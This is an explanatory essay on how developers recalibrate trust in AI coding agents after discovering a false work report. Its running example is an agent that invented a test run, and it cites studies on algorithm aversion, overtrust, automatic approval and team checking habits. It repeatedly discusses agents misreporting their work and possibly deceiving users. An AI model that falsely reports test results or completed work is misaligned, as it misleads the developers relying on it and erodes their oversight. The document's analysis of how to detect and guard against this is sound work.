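The rule assumes that a check catches every falsehood. If it catches only half, it saves half as much time, and the threshold doubles to 20%. At a false-report rate of 15%, for instance, a 6-minute check saves 9 minutes on average if it catches every falsehood, but only 4.5 if it catches half. If her checks are poor, she should look for a better one or give the agent work in which a falsehood does less damage, rather than trust the agent more.

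A weak check also leaves doubt about work that passes it. If 20% of reports are false and the check misses half of them, about 11% of the reports that pass are false. A developer who rechecks "verified" work may therefore be sensible.

Redoing the work by hand is harder to justify. If that takes 30 minutes and a reliable check takes 6, she would save time on average by checking first and redoing only what fails, unless more than 80% of the agent's work is wrong.

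### Abandoning the better forecaster

The best-known evidence of overcorrection comes from statistical forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how business students had performed relative to their classmates. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. All of them then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for 10 more students. On average, the model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 and their own $1.38.

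People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not detectably lower people's confidence in themselves.

The same thing happened when the model was far better than the people. In another of the studies, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8. People who had seen both sets of predictions were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

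Some of their lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer. However, people who had seen both the model and themselves perform estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks, which was too high, while people with no experience guessed 5.1. Some participants also did not bet on the model even though they thought it more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Among participants who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model err bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

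These models produced no descriptions of themselves, and participants saw every error, so the studies don't measure the additional distrust that a false report can justify. Participants also had to accept all the model's remaining predictions or none, whereas a developer can keep an agent's edits and check its claims about tests.

### Giving people some control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later relaxed the all-or-nothing choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They told 288 people that a model for predicting school pupils' maths results was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Even slight control raised that share in a study of 816 people, where 47% chose a model they couldn't change, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68%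 chose one they could adjust by only 2.

Those participants had only read about the model's errors. A further study is closer to the developer's situation because its 818 participants used the model for ten predictions and then learned how inaccurate those had been. For the next ten, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. Part of this gap may instead be because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they had no feedback on their own errors.

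Control can also bring people back to a system without improving their decisions. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report a study in which 1,040 people predicted airline passenger rankings. When participants could overrule ten of the model's twenty predictions by any amount, the share who chose the model rose from 47% to 77%, but their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't change the model's predictions.

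For a coding agent, the natural equivalent is to let the developer edit the agent's changes or keep only some of them. This works better for code than for the agent's reports, because editing can improve a shipping calculation but can't make an invented test result true.

### Newer AI systems

The benefit of giving users control has held up with a more modern model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a machine-learning model that was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. When people could change each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not change the predictions.

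The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining how an agent works may therefore do little to reduce blanket distrust.

Evidence suggests that people react more mildly to errors by generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

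| Errors seen | Average bid | Value if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the reward. When the tool made five times as many errors, the average bid fell by less than a quarter. People undervalued the tool most when it was most accurate, which looks more like general caution than an overreaction to mistakes. They may also have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt. They did not penalise errors on simple diagrams significantly more than errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to. The experiment doesn't contradict the forecasting studies, because it didn't compare the tool with a human and every group had seen the tool perform.

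Good past performance may raise people's expectations less when it comes from an AI. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Past success raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. If users treat agents the same way, an agent would need a longer run of accurate reports than a human colleague would to regain the same reliance.

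### When users can judge only some of the work

A user often understands one part of an agent's work much better than another. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested whether errors in the part people understand affect their trust in the rest. They asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI's identifications of either shapes or animals. Half the pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and half showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat. Nobody told participants whether the AI was right.

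The AI was accurate for the first ten pictures, mostly wrong for the next ten and accurate again for the last ten. Trust fell during the middle ten from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes, and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

Distrust spread from familiar pictures, where people could see the errors, to unfamiliar ones. The odds that a participant accepted the AI's identification of an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just got a familiar picture right as if it had just got one wrong. Someone who accepted half of these identifications after a visible error would accept about 62% after a visible success.

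This spread was reasonable because the AI's accuracy fell on both kinds of picture. Pareek and colleagues warn that the same habit could produce undue distrust of an AI that is good at one kind and bad at the other, a case the experiment didn't test. The habit also didn't help people much here, since they judged the unfamiliar identifications correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

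After the bad period, the AI either said nothing or displayed one of four messages. Its accuracy then recovered equally in every group. Saying that its underlying model had been updated worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than saying nothing. An apology was the next most effective, clearly more so than a denial, which was the least effective. A promise to do better worked about as well as saying nothing.

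The update message raised trust above its original level, although the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start. The experimenters had scripted both the errors and the recovery, so there was no update. This message was the most effective in the experiment, but a company that used it without changing its agent would be giving users another false self-description.

### When distrust spreads to other agents

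Distrust can also spread from the agent that made the false report to agents that had nothing to do with it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It also describes a moral double standard, in which people's distrust spread more strongly from one AI that behaved harmfully to all AI systems than from one human to other humans.

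*The AI Double Standard* (2024) examined this spread in two experiments that compared an immoral act with a morally neutral one. One asked participants about assistants specifically, and the other about AIs or humans in general. Judgements of character are more relevant to a false report than judgements of forecasting skill are, but they don't show whether someone would refuse to use another coding agent.

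Some distrust can justifiably spread from one agent to another when they share a cause of error. Suppose the developer's company runs another coding agent on the same model as the shipping agent. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that this model tends to invent test results, which would make 20% of its test reports false instead of 2%. Overall, she estimates a 6.5% chance that a test report from either agent is false, which is below the 10% threshold for a 6-minute check.

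After one false report from the shipping agent, the chance that the model has this tendency rises to 77%, and her estimate for both agents rises to about 16%. She should now check the other agent's test claims too, even though it has done nothing wrong. If that agent ran on an unrelated model and used different tools, the incident would give her much less reason to change how she treats it.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less often an AI agent paid to check a teammate with a good record. After a failure, some models rechecked mainly the teammate responsible, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Models that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. These results aren't evidence of how people behave, but a company could apply the same measure to its staff by comparing how much they check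 the agent at fault with how much they check the others.

### Signs and remedies

No single behaviour proves that a user has overcorrected, and neither does a higher rate of under-reliance. The table lists some more specific signs, along with good reasons a user might have for the same behaviour. The team should rule out those reasons before trying to change the user's mind.

| Sign | Possible good reason | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
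|---|---|---|---|
| She redoes work that a check has confirmed | The check is weak or covered only part of the work | Show what the check covered, and improve it if necessary | The cost calculation above; no experiment |
| She refuses tasks unrelated to the falsehood | A mistake there would be costly or hard to detect | Start with a small task whose result she can judge herself | Indirect: Pareek and colleagues found that visible successes raised acceptance of other answers |
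| She rejects a whole piece of work over one false claim | Its parts depend on one another | Let her edit the work or keep parts of it | Experiments with forecasts by Dietvorst and colleagues and Bohlen and colleagues |
| She checks just as much after a long run of verified reports | The run included little bad news, or a falsehood would be very costly | Agree beforehand what record would justify fewer checks | Inference |
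| She avoids all AI agents | They share a model or tools | Find out what they share, and keep a separate record for each | Inference |

A small task that she can judge herself is a fair remedy only if it resembles the work she is refusing.

Showing her that the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does may not be enough to change her behaviour. In the forecasting studies, most people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but this didn't stop them from avoiding it. The comparison is still worth giving her, because she can see from it whether she would do any better without the agent.

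### When broad distrust is reasonable

A user who has found one false claim often can't tell which of the others are false. Until she learns more, they all seem to her equally likely to be false, so it may be unfair to call her distrust excessive just because it covers claims that turn out to be true.

Suppose an agent makes 50 claims about tests, 14 of them false, and 50 about edits, one of them false. The developer knows that about 15% of the claims are false, but not how the false ones are split between tests and edits. If each check takes 6 minutes and each false claim she misses wastes 60, her options compare as follows.

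| What she does | Time checking | Time lost to falsehoods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 minutes | 900 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Checks everything | 600 minutes | 0 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Checks only claims about tests | 300 minutes | 60 minutes | 360 minutes |

Checking everything is the better of her two options at first. It becomes an overcorrection only once she has good evidence that the agent's false claims are mostly about tests. Showing her that evidence saves her four hours, which is more useful than urging her to be more trusting.

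Broad distrust has other support. False claims tended to occur together in Yang and colleagues' random sample. Pareek's participants were right to carry their doubts over to pictures they couldn't judge. If an agent might be deliberately deceiving its users, its accuracy on claims they routinely check would be poor evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

These arguments support checking all of an agent's work better than they support refusing to use it. A developer who checks everything gradually learns which claims she can accept, so her distrust can become more selective. She can't learn this if she stops giving the agent work. Refusal still makes sense for work she has no way to check.

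## Recognising a return to unchecked use

A return to unchecked use is harder to notice than blanket distrust. A developer who checks too much can see the hours she spends on it. If she drifts back to accepting her agent's claims without checking them, she saves time every day and sees no downside until a false claim causes damage.

### Why checking fades

Every check takes effort, and most find no error, even when one report in five is false. Users seldom discover the false reports they don't check. The shipping developer learned that the agent had invented the test run only because she opened the command log for another reason.

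Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 reports are false. The user's checks catch every false report they cover, and one in ten of the false reports she doesn't check is discovered anyway, for instance when a customer complains.

| Reports she checks | False reports her checks find | False reports that surface anyway | Total she notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
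| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent is equally unreliable in every row, but looks better the less she checks. If a check is worth making only when more than 10% of reports are false, as in the earlier example, she would conclude from the third row that she could stop checking. Her mistake would be dividing the falsehoods she noticed by all 100 reports. If she picks the 20 at random and counts only those, she finds 4 false reports in 20, the true rate.

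Polished work may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. When Claude produced something like an app or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations, and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. These users may have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

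### An adviser that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop taking advice from a source with a bad record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

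| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer? | Participant's confidence on the last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |
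| 4: another person | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | – |

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates, and used a model that OpenAI has since retired. The fourth had 263 participants, recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants learned after each of four conversations that the adviser had been wrong, yet 61% adopted its fifth answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway because they were unsure. But these participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed a source they considered unreliable.

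Their confidence in their own answers helps explain this. They had felt sure about the first four questions, and by the fourth only 35% of those who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer. They had felt unsure about the fifth. In the third experiment, where the last question was the one they were most confidently right about, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 21%. A developer may similarly stay sceptical of claims about code she knows well but accept claims about unfamiliar code, where she most needs independent evidence.

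Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback adopted 81% of the true answers the adviser argued for and 48% of the false ones. Yet rejecting many of its false claims did not make them warier of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that a source is unreliable. If so, a developer who finds a claim odd and ignores it may trust the next report as much as before.

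Argument also mattered in the third experiment, where some participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. When participants got no feedback, an always-wrong source persuaded 16% of those given a hint and 48% of those given a conversation. This suggests that a fluent explanation can make people disregard a source's poor record, or at least keep them from noticing it.

In the fourth experiment, when participants disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50% if it was a person. Participants generally relied on the models heavily at first and did so less only when feedback exposed errors. Accepting an AI's answer may therefore be the default many users return to.

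In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated accidental error almost as likely an explanation (5.7 out of 7) as the true one, that the adviser had been instructed to mislead them (5.9). A user who decides the errors were accidental might relax her checks sooner than she should.

These participants judged advice, not work reports, and earned nothing for being right. They received feedback either after every answer or never, so none of them experienced feedback stopping, as it does for a developer who gives up checking. The experiments therefore show that people can keep relying on a bad source, but not that they return to it after leaving. The bathing robot study described earlier comes closer, because ratings of the robot recovered while its errors continued.

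### Following a robot that had just failed

People sometimes keep relying on a machine even though they have just watched it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each of 26 people through a building and did it badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 people followed it. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had not expected everyone to follow it.

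In the simulated office described earlier, by contrast, only 24% of people followed a robot that had taken a detour and said nothing about it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few participants in the real building, because 13 out of 13 people following the robot would be very rare if the true rate were anywhere near 24%. Time pressure alone can't explain it, because people in the simulation were also in a hurry. A physical robot in a smoky corridor may seem more authoritative than one on a screen, or people may think harder about their options when they are in no danger.

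Trust also fell sharply in the forecasting and betting experiments, where people had time to think and could use their own judgement instead. A developer with an hour to spare is in a similar position. If a release is due in five minutes, she may be closer to the people in the smoke experiment, and may stop checking the agent's work even though she got into the habit after the false report.

Robinette, Li and colleagues conclude that emergency robots must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. An agent that misreports its work can't be the only source of that warning.

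### What developers do over months

Experiments that last an hour can't show how habits change. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked the same 95 software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025 to rate how AI tools had changed the time they spent on six tasks. Over the six months, the balance shifted modestly from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

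The average combined changes in both directions, with 40% of engineers moving towards spending more time reviewing code and 23% towards less. One engineer recalled having done "a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while another described a growing burden of checking that code was correct, maintainable and secure. Some users evidently do relax, but the study gives no reason to assume that all will. If the tools produce more code, engineers can also spend more time reviewing overall while checking each change less carefully. The engineers reported their own impressions, and the study did not select people who had caught a false report.

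People who say they distrust AI may still use its output without checking it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools in development or planned to, and 47.1% used them daily, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them distrusted AI tools that they used or planned to use. That is risky unless they check the output, and these figures don't show whether they do. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2026 and does not survey a random sample, so comparisons with later years need care.

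Usage data come closer to behaviour. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as part of a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Part of the shift may simply be that people adjusted a default setting to suit themselves. Users whom the agent had badly let down may also have left before they became experienced.

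This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about false reports, because a developer who often interrupts the agent while it is working could still accept its final "Done" without opening the log.

Approval can become automatic within a single session. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to promote an automatic alternative to manual approval. Still, the fall is consistent with people no longer reading requests that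 are almost always safe.

In ordinary use, people approve nearly all permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Plans may need changing more often, or people may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

### How the habit spreads through a team

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates what might happen when colleagues can see one another accept AI answers without checking them. The simulation contains no data from real users, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions.

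Each of 400 simulated users repeatedly chooses between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and checking it. Checking reveals how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that errs on the optimistic side, much as undiscovered false reports flatter an agent. The appeal of accepting an answer unchecked is:

expected quality of the answer − effort of using the AI + *s* × share of colleagues who recently accepted unchecked

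The variable *s* measures how strongly people follow their colleagues. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users checked its work 29% of the time when *s* was zero and 0.2% of the time when it was 0.6. The decline was gradual, so a manager might not notice it.

Biswas then tried three remedies with *s* at 0.3, where users checked only 4% of the time. Letting them see colleagues check raised this to 100%. Weakening the influence of unchecked use raised it to 17%, and making checks easier raised it to 12%. The ranking depends partly on the settings, because the simulation gave visible checking more than three times as much influence as visible unchecked use. When visible checking had less influence, checking recovered only partially. The result is a reason for a team to try making checks visible, but not evidence that this works better than making them easier.

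### Telling drift from earned recovery

A developer who checks less than she did just after the discovery may have a good reason. The agent's reports may have improved, a false report may now do less damage, or a test server may be doing the checking for her. She may also have learned which claims to doubt and be checking only those, like the colleague in the 50-report example.

To find out whether an agent's reports have improved, a user needs to compare random samples of similar work from before and after the supposed improvement. If 12 of 60 reports were false in the first sample and 3 of 60 in the second, the fall is unlikely to be luck. A fall from 4 in 20 to 1 in 20 is the same percentage drop but could easily be chance. Both samples should include tasks that went badly.

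A user's reliance on an agent can also be right by accident. If she had already stopped checking its reports when the company fixed the agent without announcing it, accepting them might now be reasonable. But she would have accepted them without the fix too, and she would not notice if a later update undid it.

Automatic safeguards can justify dropping some checks but not others. Since August 2026, Claude Code on most individual and team plans has by default used an automated check to block risky actions, so users don't have to approve each command. That check doesn't verify that the agent's final report is true, so users who stop approving commands still need to check the claims that matter.

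### Warning signs

The signs below are inferences from the evidence above, and none of them proves that a user has drifted.

- Checking has fallen, but nobody can point to a fix, a new safeguard or a run of verified reports that would justify it.
- Customers and colleagues find the false reports before the user's own checks do. In the first table, this happens as checking falls towards zero.
- The user accepts long reports as quickly as short ones, or within seconds of their arrival.
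- She questions claims about code she knows and accepts claims about code she doesn't.
- She says that she distrusts the agent but can't remember when she last opened a log.
- Her checks stop whenever a deadline approaches.

The planted false reports described earlier are a more direct test. If a user catches most of them just after the discovery but misses most of them three months later, her checking has declined, regardless of how she rates her trust in the agent.

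### Keeping some checks going

The staged return of work described earlier never reduces checking to zero, because a user who stops checking won't see the evidence that she should start again. If each check takes six minutes, checking one report in ten takes an hour per 100 reports. Those ten checks will usually catch at least one false report if 20% of reports are false. If only 5% are false, the chance of catching one is 40%, so several colleagues need to pool their results to detect a smaller problem reliably.

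Software should choose which of the agent's reports the user checks, since a busy user will tend to pick the easiest ones. It should also require the user to identify the evidence they looked at, such as the log entry for a test run, because users would soon click a button marked "checked" as automatically as they approve permission requests. A few checks that require judgement are probably better than a prompt on every report.

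The evidence has to be independent of the agent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests no longer provide independent evidence that the code is right. The developer shipping the code can rely more on tests that existed before the agent started, or that a colleague wrote from the requirements.

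Users also need to learn whether the reports they accepted were true. When a bug appears three weeks later, someone should trace it to the claim that concealed it, correct the agent's record and tell the person who accepted the report. The notice could read:

> On 3 March you accepted a false report that the new shipping rate worked for overseas orders. Of the 20 reports we have checked at random since then, 3 contained a false claim.

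The second figure keeps the reader from judging the agent by a single memorable failure or a long period with no known failures. It also gives the number of reports checked, so that she doesn't mistake unchecked reports for accurate ones.

Feedback won't be enough where she can't judge a claim herself. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues had perfect feedback and knew that the adviser was unreliable, but often followed it when unsure. For such claims, the team should require outside evidence before anyone can act on the report. The shipping developer's team could block any merge until the test server has posted its own result, even when a release is due within minutes.
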